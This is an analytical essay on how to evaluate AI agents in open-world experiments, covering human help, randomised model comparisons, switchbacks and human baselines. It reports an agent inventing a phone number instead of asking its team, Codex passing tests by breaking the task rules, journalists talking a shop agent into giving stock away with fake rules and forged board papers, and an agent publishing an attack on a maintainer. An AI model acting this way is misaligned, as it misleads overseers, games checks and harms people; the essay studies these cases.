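| Only help that Apple's rules did not require | 2 |
| Only help that the team blamed on the agent | 1 |
| Help blamed on the agent, plus help it should have asked for | 2 |

The last row includes a phone number. Apple's review form required one, and the agent made one up instead of asking the team. Asking would have been better behavior, but it could have raised the count. The team had told the agent that it would be judged on unnecessary requests for help, and Kapoor and colleagues think this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

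They also say that classing the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgment call. That choice seems right for a claim about the model, but the crash should count in a claim about the whole agent, because OpenClaw is part of the agent and other users may have to restart it too.

None of these counts includes the preparation. The team spent about eight hours and $50 on setup, and did two dry runs to find and fix bugs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a spammer would have to prepare only once. Spread over 1,000 apps, eight hours is about 29 seconds per app. The steps that Apple requires matter more because they recur with each app. If each app needed three of them and each took a person two minutes, 1,000 apps would take 100 hours. Those steps would greatly affect how quickly someone could flood the App Store, though they are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

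It is also unclear how much the one avoidable intervention helped. A team member suggested reusing the old login details and clearing the two-factor check, but the agent used a stored access key it found instead. The suggestion may have prompted this, or the agent might have found the key anyway. The suggestion may have come before or after the agent submitted the app to Apple. Kapoor and colleagues say the key let the agent resume monitoring, which suggests that Apple already had the app, but they also say the agent asked for the login details before it invented the phone number. If Apple already had the app, the agent had submitted it without any avoidable help.

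Most projects report less than this. Kapoor and colleagues summarise the human role in ten open-world evaluations, labelling five "setup-only" and two "monitoring". They label the AI Village "setup-only", although visitors could talk to its agents until the organisers closed the chat. They label Project Vend "monitoring", but Anthropic says its agents still needed a lot of human support. People checked every purchase, stocked the shelves, and took back control after Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected CEO.

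### One experiment with and without guidance

*Can You Train a Computer?*, by the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos, describes a March 2026 experiment that was closer to a controlled test of human help. Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that works as a simple computer. The computer has a single instruction, which subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or less. The network had to carry out one instruction at a time and pass a set of tests with 99% accuracy.

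In the first round, Codex and Claude Code worked mostly alone. Both tried to train the network on examples and failed. Codex then put parts of the calculation into ordinary code, which passed the tests but broke the rules. Claude Code also took a shortcut, but after Papailiopoulos asked whether its design was a real transformer, it built a proper one, set the weights by hand and passed.

In the second round, he guided the agents. Claude Code received 22 messages and trained a network that gave correct results on more than 99.5% of about 800 tests with unfamiliar programs. Codex received about 26 messages and never reached 99%.

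Kapoor and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, summarise this as failure without human guidance and success for Claude Code with it. But Claude Code did meet the original instructions in the first round, after a question from a person, because they allowed hand-set weights. In the second round, Papailiopoulos wanted a trained network, and the agents had more time. Claude Code also had an easier problem, because he had asked it to match the size of a historic computer. Its network handled numbers from −128 to 127, while Codex's handled numbers up to about 8 million. Codex mostly failed on large numbers, which Claude Code's network did not have to handle.

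The message counts are a poor measure of how much help each agent got. Most of the messages to Codex were instructions to keep trying or to use a bigger model. One message to Claude Code was a suggestion to split numbers into bytes, which cut the network's vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. Papailiopoulos calls this arguably the most important reason the training worked.

Papailiopoulos concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement. This is plausible, and for Claude Code he can point to the specific idea that helped. But he also says he would reject the comparison between the two agents as confounded, and his conclusion has the same problem, because the agent that got direction was a different agent with an easier task. A fairer test would give both agents the small number range, give the byte suggestion to half the runs of each, and then leave them all alone. He considered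 rerunning the experiment under identical conditions but thought it would answer a less interesting question, although that answer would be more useful for attribution.

### Customers and reviewers

The people an agent deals with can change the result without intervening in how the agent runs. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections to the CRUX app, even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had formatting errors. Stricter reviewers might have rejected it, and the experiment did not test how the agent would have responded to a rejection. In Project Vend, customers exploited the agent but sometimes also saved it from mistakes. Claudius and its CEO agent were ready to sign a contract for future onion deliveries until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

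Anthropic's own staff had largely lost interest in trying to break the shop, so in late 2025 the company invited the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, which was keen to try, to test the setups from both phases. The *Journal*'s Joanna Stern describes the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The first version of Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After one sent more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, Claudius announced that everything was free for a day. After another cited a fake company rule, Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, resisted for a while. Then the journalist who had sent the 140 messages produced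 forged board papers that suspended the CEO's powers, and everything became free again.

Anthropic's own shop, with a similar design, had mostly profitable weeks by December. The customers are probably the main reason for the difference, but they were not the only one:

- **Spending.** Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the newsroom agent could make purchases of up to $80 by itself. In Anthropic's shop, a person checked every purchase. The newsroom agent also bought a PlayStation 5, which costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably let that through.
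- **Time to adjust.** Anthropic had months to improve its own shop, but the newsroom trial lasted only three weeks.
- **Volume of messages.** Anthropic and Andon Labs said the agent might have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Seventy customers can fill it much faster than a handful, even if none of them is trying to cheat.

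Anthropic could have separated the effect of the number of messages from the effect of their content by clearing the agent's context every night, or by sending it the same number of ordinary orders. The trial is also a poor comparison of the two versions, because the journalists had practised on the first for a week before they tried the second. The second may have been harder to fool and still have failed. Giving each version to a random half of the newsroom from the start would have fixed this, but only if the two halves didn't share their tricks.

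The trial is much stronger as proof that such a failure can happen, because it shows that determined people could talk both versions into giving away their stock. Anthropic says the model had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use, so the result may not apply to those models.

### Agents that may not be acting alone

Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a person is involved. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and the end of humanity soon attracted worldwide attention. But owners could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out from the timing of posts which agents were acting on their own.

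Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a regular schedule, in this case every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent acting alone would post at even intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li scores each account by how irregular the gaps between its posts are, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li counts scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this definition, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral topics to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

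Using the agents' schedule is clever, but these figures are uncertain. The other 82% of accounts posted too rarely to classify. Li had no accounts whose prompting was already known to test the method on, so its error rate is unknown. Promotional wording and the type of Twitter account that owned the agent had no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence, but some of them may not capture it.

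Agents do not have to post every time they wake up, either. If an agent posts at a random fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of them has a CoV of 0.71, which Li would call unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them. The method therefore probably misses many autonomous agents. It may also include some simple scripts, since the accounts that Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day and a four-hour schedule allows only six wake-ups. Regular timing is evidence of automation, but a person can set up and direct that automation.

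Li's main check uses the outage that began on January 31, when Moltbook went offline after the security breach. People had to reconnect their agents when the site came back. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li does not explain why the overall figure is so far below the 54.8%. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, but writes elsewhere in the paper that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did.

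The outage may also have distorted the scores. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted every four hours for the full two weeks, except during the outage, would have a CoV of about 1.0 with a 44-hour gap and about 1.6 with a 68-hour gap. The only gaps Li mentions removing are those shorter than a second. If the outage stayed in the data, an agent like this could count as human-influenced. This would particularly affect accounts that posted before the outage and came back quickly, so it might explain part of the 87.7%.

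The finding about viral topics is weak because Li could classify only four of the six first posters by their timing. If those four were drawn at random from the classified accounts, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous.

Li is probably right that people were behind much of what went viral. Better evidence for this comes from other investigators Li cites, one of whom traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. But the 54.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many accounts had human help. Researchers could test the method by running their own agents on a similar site, prompting half of them by hand, and checking whether it classifies each one correctly.

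### When the operator comes forward

A case from February 2026 shows how much can remain uncertain even after an operator explains what happened. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library for Python. Willison (2026) reports that Shambaugh closed a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

In a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh reports that the agent published the attack on him eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, during which it acted at regular intervals day and night. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was taking the actions, but a person could still have sent one message telling the agent to retaliate.

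According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and described sending mostly short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which contained the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down and to push back when necessary. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

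Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. These seem reasonable as rough guesses, but nobody has been able to verify the operator's account. Shambaugh bases the 5% partly on Li's study. He says it found that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but Li's figure is the share of classified accounts with irregular timing.

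An intervention count would badly understate the operator's role, even if the operator's account is true. The count before the attack would be close to zero because nobody stepped in. But the operator had given the agent a personality file, told it to answer people without asking first, and left it running for six days after the attack. Any of these could have mattered more than a few corrections during the run.

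### Recording help and testing its effect

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. It is also worth recording who helped and whether the agent asked. The request for login details in CRUX #1 shows what an entry might look like:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the help began and ended, and what stage the task had reached | Apparently while monitoring Apple's review |
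| Reason | What had gone wrong | The agent could not find its login details |
| Who | Operator, customer, platform staff or someone else | A member of the team |
| What they supplied | The exact words, files or actions | A suggestion to reuse the old details and clear the two-factor check |
| Whether the agent asked | Yes or no, with the request | Yes |

The record should also include the starting instructions, any later changes to them, and times when the agent should have asked for help but did not. Without that last item, the record would omit the made-up phone number.

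Sorting entries by type makes them easier to compare. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for materials research, has separate categories for supplying missing information, correcting a local mistake, changing the goal, and ruling a method in or out. Categories like these would distinguish the byte suggestion from a message telling an agent to keep trying.

It is sometimes hard to separate people's contributions from the agent's. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a research project and says that people never made tactical decisions, such as which hypothesis to test. But one intervention made the agent read its full research log at the start of each session, which could easily have changed the hypotheses it chose.

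Robotics researchers face a similar problem when a person briefly takes over a robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that such a run counts as assisted even if the robot then finishes the task by itself. It also says that fewer interventions are not necessarily an improvement if failures increase.

A good record shows what help an agent received, but not what would have happened without it. Estimating the effect of help requires paired arms, one with help available and one without. The experimenter should assign runs to the arms at random. Otherwise, operators will tend to help the runs that are going badly, and help may appear to cause failure.

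For CRUX #1 this would be fairly cheap. Developing and submitting the app cost only about $25, and most of the remaining $975 went on checking whether Apple had approved it. Suppose that 50% of runs without help and 90% of runs with help get as far as being ready to submit. The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5)² ≈ 17

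in each arm. At $25 each, 34 runs would cost about $850, less than the original experiment. Stopping just before submission, as the team did in its dry runs, would avoid sending Apple's reviewers 34 breathing apps.

In a third arm, the team could answer every request for help with "keep trying". This would separate the effect of useful information from the effect of getting a reply and trying again. The team could also save a copy of the virtual Mac whenever the agent asks for help, then test a different reply in each of several copies. The comparison would be more precise because the copies would share the same history. This would work only for the parts of the task inside the machine, since the team can't copy people such as Apple's reviewers or customers in a newsroom.

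## Assigning models to people at random

An experimenter cannot copy people but can assign each person a model at random. On average, the people who get the stronger model will then be no shrewder than the others and have no better things to sell. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the cause. Such experiments are rare for agents that deal with one another. Zhu et al. (2026) note in *Choose Your Agent* that experimental data remain scarce for settings where one person's AI help changes what other people can earn.

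### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should bargain. Each agent received a custom prompt based on these answers and had $100 to spend. Software on Slack, the company's chat system, then gave agents turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in after the start, so operators could not help one model more than the other.

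Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only Run A was real. After the experiment, people handed over the goods their agents had traded in that run, where 186 deals totaled just over $4,000. Participants filled in a survey before they learned which run was real and how the runs differed.

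A lottery among 69 people can still happen to give Opus to the owners of the best bicycles. Anthropic therefore compared each person with themselves. For the number of deals, it fitted an equation of this form to Runs B and C:

deals(*i*, *r*) = *a*(*i*) + *b* × Opus(*i*, *r*) + luck

Here *i* is the person, *r* is the run, and Opus(*i*, *r*) is 1 if that person had Opus in that run and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect *a*(*i*) is a separate constant for each person. It accounts for everything about the person that stayed the same in both runs, such as their goods, instructions and minimum prices. With two runs, *b* is the average difference between people's results with Opus and their own results with Haiku. Someone who drew the same model twice doesn't affect *b*. Anthropic mentions 28 people who drew different models.

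The main estimates are:

| Outcome | Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | p-value | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | Runs B and C |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | 1,150 listings in Runs B and C |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one run and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 | 44 items |
| Price when the seller has Opus | +$2.68 | 0.030 | 782 transactions in all four runs |
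| Price when the buyer has Opus | −$2.45 | 0.015 | The same 782 transactions |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 | Survey |

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. The result for deals is the firmest, and the effect is large. Each deal has two parties, so the average person in Run A took part in about 5.4 deals, and two more would be an increase of over a third.

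Anthropic correctly describes the model's effect on an item's chance of selling as not statistically significant. But the estimate is compatible with an effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 13 percentage points, so it is poor evidence that the model had no effect on sales.

The price effects are roughly 13% of the average price of $20.05. By comparison, Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. In Anthropic's examples, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38, and a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. These gaps are seven or eight times the average gap of $3.64.

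All the price estimates have a weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, because the lottery determined who had which model but not which items sold. Suppose Haiku sells a lamp only when an eager buyer turns up, while Opus also sells it to reluctant buyers at a discount. Opus would then have the lower average price even though its user did better. Anthropic says its figures might instead overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. But finding a keen buyer also helps the user, so including it would overstate how well Opus haggles, though not how much it helps.

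Counting every listed item would avoid this problem. Each sold item would score its price minus the lowest price its owner would accept, and each unsold item would score zero. Anthropic has the minimum prices from the interviews, so it could calculate this without another experiment.

The satisfaction result only weakly supports Anthropic's conclusion that people with Haiku did not notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Even if 70% of such people truly preferred the Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about half the time. The fairness ratings for each deal are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, since they averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. But people may have noticed a $3 difference on a second-hand item and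 not minded.

Both models used the same turn-taking software and the same kind of prompt, so the estimates apply to that scaffold. A rule that made every agent wait for a second bid before accepting the first might help Haiku more than Opus and narrow the gap. The experiment also had no comparison arm in which people haggled for themselves. Haiku's users did worse than Opus's, but they may still have done better than they would have in person.

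### The model or the instructions

Anthropic also concludes that the model mattered much more than what people told their agents to do. To test this, it had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778).

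This compares a factor that Anthropic assigned at random with one that people chose. Each person's instructions were the same in all four runs, so Anthropic had to compare different people with different goods. That is less precise than comparing the same person under different instructions, and it is open to confounding. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale was 5.2 points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, but the p-value was 0.43, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +18 points. For aggressive buyers, the plausible range includes a saving as large as the $2.45 that Opus buyers saved. Anthropic measured the effect of the model more precisely but did not show that it was larger.

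Adjusting for asking prices is also debatable. The adjustment is right if aggressive sellers asked for more because they owned more expensive things. But if they set high asking prices because they meant to drive a hard bargain, the adjustment removes part of the effect of being aggressive.

Imas, Lee and Misra reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions* (2025). They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for agents that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 for trading the car in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. People earned a bigger bonus for a better result and could test their playbooks as often as they liked. Everyone had the same car and the same goal, so when the researchers ran the agents against one another, any differences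 beyond the model's own randomness had to come from the playbooks.

Imas and colleagues found that the writers' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in results. Embeddings (numerical representations of the playbooks' text) explained 63%, although some of that could be overfitting. Switching to better models made little difference.

The two experiments can be reconciled, because how much a factor matters depends on how much its versions differ. Project Deal compared a frontier model with a small one, but reduced the instructions to a yes-or-no label on a short chat. In the other experiment, people were paid for results and wrote whole playbooks, so their instructions probably differed much more than those of the colleagues in Project Deal, at least one of whom wanted above all to seem nice.

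Aggression may also be the wrong instruction to look at. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants wrote prompts for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents in the contest tended to do worse. Good instructions could therefore improve an agent's results a lot, even if telling it to be tough doesn't help.

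A fair comparison requires the experimenter to set both the model and the instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes closer to this. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books, and Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This supports Anthropic's view better than Project Deal does, but only for the instructions Anthropic tried.

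### What happens when everyone upgrades

Random assignment removes confounding but not interference. In Runs B and C, Opus and Haiku agents traded with each other and competed for the same goods, so one person's model affected other people's results. The two price effects show how. Taking a deal between two Haiku agents as the starting point, and assuming as Anthropic's model does that the effects simply add up, the price of an item changes as follows:

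| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus seller | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

A person who upgrades alone gains about $2.50 on each deal. If everyone upgrades, prices barely change, and neither buyers nor sellers gain.

Anthropic's average prices show a similar pattern, with Opus sellers getting $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different goods, and the same-item estimate accounts for only $2.45 of the $5.55 gap. Whatever its true size, the extra money that Haiku buyers pay goes to the sellers, so price effects mostly measure the value that an agent takes from the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the value that an agent creates from the value that it takes in this way, or destroys by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

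Extra deals could create value, because a snowboard is usually worth more to someone who wants it. But some of the two extra deals per Opus user probably came at the expense of Haiku users. As a rough check, suppose that Opus adds 2.07 deals for each person who gets it and takes none from anyone else. Upgrading the 34 or 35 Haiku users in a mixed market would then add about 36 deals, since each deal has two parties. The four runs had 782 deals, 186 of them in Run A. For the all-Opus runs to average 36 more deals than the mixed ones, Run D would have needed about 241, 55 more than Run A had with the same people, goods and model. That is possible, but it is more likely that Opus users took some of their extra deals from Haiku users.

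Interference doesn't undermine the finding that the model matters, because if Opus and Haiku had behaved identically, assigning them at random could not have changed anyone's results. Interference does affect the size of the estimate, which describes the advantage of having Opus in a market where about half the people have it.

To learn what a general upgrade would do, Anthropic needed a market in which everyone had Haiku. It could still add one cheaply, since it already has the interviews and wouldn't need people to exchange goods, as they did only in the real run. The comparison could even show that an upgrade makes things worse. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), harmless quirks in single agents might combine into unwanted results for the whole group. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to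 make markets more efficient by lowering the costs of search and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare.

Online platforms have long had this problem, because a change that helps some sellers often takes bookings from others. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites studies in which the resulting bias was as large as the effect of making the change everywhere. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proposes assigning both sides of a market at random, comparing pairs in which both sides have the new version with pairs in which neither does, and using the mixed pairs to correct for interference. This method would suit Project Deal, because runs B and C contain all the necessary pairs. It reduces the bias but doesn't remove it entirely, because all the pairs still share one market.

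### Routing customers in a shop

A shop could also assign models at random. When a customer first sends a message, the software would randomly assign them to the old or the new model and keep them on that model. In Project Vend, both models would then have faced customers who were equally tired of haggling.

The comparison can still be misleading when both models sell from the same stock. Suppose a shop has ten tungsten cubes and 20 customers who each want one, and either model would sell all ten by itself. The owner sends half the customers to each model. The new model closes deals faster and sells seven, which leaves three for the old one. Giving the new model all the customers would not increase the shop's sales, even though it sold more than twice as many cubes as the old one in the experiment.

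The best remedy depends on what is scarce. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) uses a mathematical model of a marketplace to show that when there are plenty of goods and few customers, randomising customers gives nearly the right answer, since customers rarely compete for the same item. When goods are scarce, it is better to randomise the goods. For the cubes, the owner could let each model sell a random five to any customer. Both models would sell out, and the owner would correctly see no difference in the number sold. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) gives conditions under which randomising the scarcer side removes most of the bias without making the estimate noisier.

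Routing also tests only the work that the shop can divide by customer, such as talking to customers and deciding on their discounts. Two models can't easily split the job of ordering stock for one fridge, and the ordering may matter more for profit.

### Alternating models over time

To test the whole job, the owner can randomly choose which of the two models runs everything in each period. This design is a switchback, which Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, define as one that repeatedly turns a change on and off for a whole system. All the customers in a given week deal with the same model, so the two models never compete for the last cube.

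Switching models more often does not shorten the experiment. For the invented shop, detecting a difference of $150 a month took about 126 months. If luck is independent from week to week, splitting those months into weeks leaves the total unchanged, because each week carries less information. More frequent switching does help slow changes, such as customers losing interest, affect both models about equally. If the model is assigned weekly, a thousand sales over four weeks still come from only four random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that these experiments can produce many observations but few independent assignments.

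The main weakness is carryover, in which one period affects the results of the next. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of carryover to the statistician William Cochran in 1939. A shop run by an agent has at least three kinds of carryover.

Stock is the most visible thing one model leaves to the next. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom gave away all its inventory, so a model that took over the next morning would have had nothing to sell. Cash records can also mislead. If the old model spends $300 on drinks on Sunday and the new one sells them for $450 during the week, the records show a loss for the old model and a large profit for the new one. Counting the stock at each changeover fixes most of this, provided the owner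 values it at what replacements would cost. Valuing it at the price the old model paid would count that model's bad purchases against the new one.

Reputation is harder to reset. Customers who got a tungsten cube below cost last week will try again this week, whichever model is in charge. A strict model that follows a generous one has to deal with more hagglers, and customers may have stopped asking for discounts by the time a generous model takes over from a strict one. These carried-over habits will usually make the two models look more alike than they are.

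The agent's own memory has a similar effect. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, swapped models partway through series of linked tasks, such as shopping for items that had to fit earlier purchases. The new model continued from the old one's full history and tended to pick up its habits, including how detailed its searches were and how often it checked its work. On the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models beat the smaller by nearly 50 percentage points when each worked from its own history, but the smaller model gained about 35 points when it inherited the larger model's history. In a switchback with shared memory, most of the difference between these two models could therefore disappear.

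Summarising the history reduced the copying but didn't always improve results. When the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, its average score across three kinds of task was 23.7 with the full history and 29.9 with a summary. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, a summary cut its average from 28.6 to 14.7. A fairer test would give each model its own notebook, returned to it at its next turn, and share only a plain record of stock, orders and debts. The notes would be a little out of date by then.

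The usual remedy for any remaining carryover is a burn-in period, in which the experimenter ignores data from the first part of each block while the old model's influence fades. Hu and Wager show that in systems where past effects fade quickly, halving the error in a standard switchback takes about eight times as much data without burn-in, but only a little more than four times as much with a well-chosen one. That is close to the rate for an experiment with no carryover. In the shop, dropping two days of every seven would lengthen the experiment from 126 months to about 176.

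The right burn-in depends on how long carryover lasts, which the owner won't know at first. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchbacks to find out. That is practical for a taxi app that can switch every hour, but less so for a shop whose customers may remember a free PlayStation for months. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution where carryover is large, switching is costly or the system changes rapidly. In Project Vend, carryover was probably large, and the system certainly changed rapidly.

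### Randomising whole sites

An owner with several shops can instead give each site one model and leave it there. The models then don't share stock or memory, and sites in different cities don't share customers. But the number of sites limits how strong the evidence can be. With four machines, as Project Vend had, and two for each model, there are only six possible assignments. Even if both machines with the new model beat both of the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in six. With eight sites, four for each model, the chance that all four with the new model would come out ahead by luck falls to one in 70.

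Combining sites with switching gives many more possible assignments. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* develops designs in which many units switch at once while the two versions stay balanced. Anthropic could have randomly chosen each month which two of its four machines ran the new model. Over six months, this would have allowed 46,656 schedules, and events that affected every office in the same month would have cancelled out in the comparison between models. The two San Francisco machines share customers, so they would have to count as one site unless Anthropic moved one to another city.

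## Human operators as the baseline

Even with random assignment, a comparison between models shows only which one does better, and all of them may be doing badly. The four Andon FM stations, for example, all earned very little. The agents may have been poor salespeople, or a person with $20, the same software and an unknown station might have earned just as little.

A human arm, in which people attempt the agent's task, helps to distinguish a weak agent from a task that nobody could do well under those conditions. Much depends on what the people may use. Suppose that the agent in the invented shop loses $50 in a month. A person who runs the shop through the agent's own chat window and tools makes $100. A person who stands in the shop, phones suppliers and keeps a spreadsheet makes $700. The gap of $750 between the agent and the ordinary shopkeeper then splits in two:

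700 − (−50) = (700 − 100) + (100 − (−50)) = 600 + 150

The conditions reduce a person's earnings by $600, and the agent earns $150 less than a person who works under them. An owner who knew only that shopkeepers make $700 would blame the agent for the whole $750 shortfall. Dividing the shortfall this way is only approximate for the agent, because working through text may hamper a person much more than it hampers a language model.

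### Choosing the people and their conditions

The choice of people for the baseline depends on the claim being tested. A novice's success shows that the task is possible, but a novice's failure proves little. A claim that an agent can replace professionals must be tested against professionals, and even they may be partly novices in an unfamiliar setting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, generally gives people the same instructions and means of acting as the agents. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these people know less about the task than professionals who do similar work every day, so its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need.

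Human participants' incentives can greatly affect how an AI model compares with them. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, uses METR's data to calculate a time horizon from the point where a model's results and people's results cross. In its discussion, the post considers a scenario in which well-motivated people do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks, which would lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes. Because the measure is so sensitive to how hard people try, it is not much use unless the participants are paid properly.

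Averages can also hide how few people did each task. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark in which agents work out hidden rules by trial and error, had 33 people use the agents' tools. They averaged 26.52 points, against 14.33 for the best model. Their averages in the three environments were 25.88, 24.29 and 47.50. If each person tried one environment, those averages are consistent with 17 people in the first, 14 in the second and two in the third. The human lead is probably real, but the evidence for it in the third environment would come from just two people.

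Many professionals now use AI at work, so experimenters have to decide whether to allow it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use Claude Code. This compares an agent with a person who has an AI assistant, which is a sensible comparison for an employer but does not show what people can do alone. The agent trailed the better of the two people on most tasks. However, the comparison set the better human attempt against the average of three successful agent builds. If people and agents were equally good, with the same normally distributed spread of scores, the better of two people would still beat that average about 71% of the time. (Counting only successful builds tilts the comparison the other way.)

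Forbidding participants to use AI has also become difficult. METR (2026) reports that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably makes its estimate of the speed-up from AI too low. A human arm without AI may have a similar problem, because it will tend to attract people who never relied much on AI.

A comparison between an agent and a human operator can give both the same amount of time or the same budget. An agent can run several helpers at once, so it may do far more than ten hours of work in ten hours. Equal budgets account for this, but the result then depends on wages and model prices, which can change even if neither the human nor the agent gets better at the job.

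People may treat a shopkeeper differently depending on whether they know it is a human or an AI. The journalists who sent forged board papers to Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, would probably not have tried them on a human. An experimenter could tell customers in both arms that the shopkeeper may be a person or an AI, and have both the human and the AI reply by text. This would better isolate the difference in skill, but it would be less realistic if the finished product will announce that it is an AI.

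Readers can judge these choices only if the report describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, has a checklist for human baselines. Under this checklist, a report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, their results, the resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of reference. Reports on open-world experiments could usefully add the participants' pay, the AI tools they could use, and what the counterparties knew.

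### One person and a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports a human baseline from one person. The benchmark, made by Andon Labs, simulates a vending-machine business. The person, who had not seen the task before, took the model's place in a chat interface for five hours, writing messages and choosing tools. They started with $500 and had a net worth of $844.05 after 67 simulated days.

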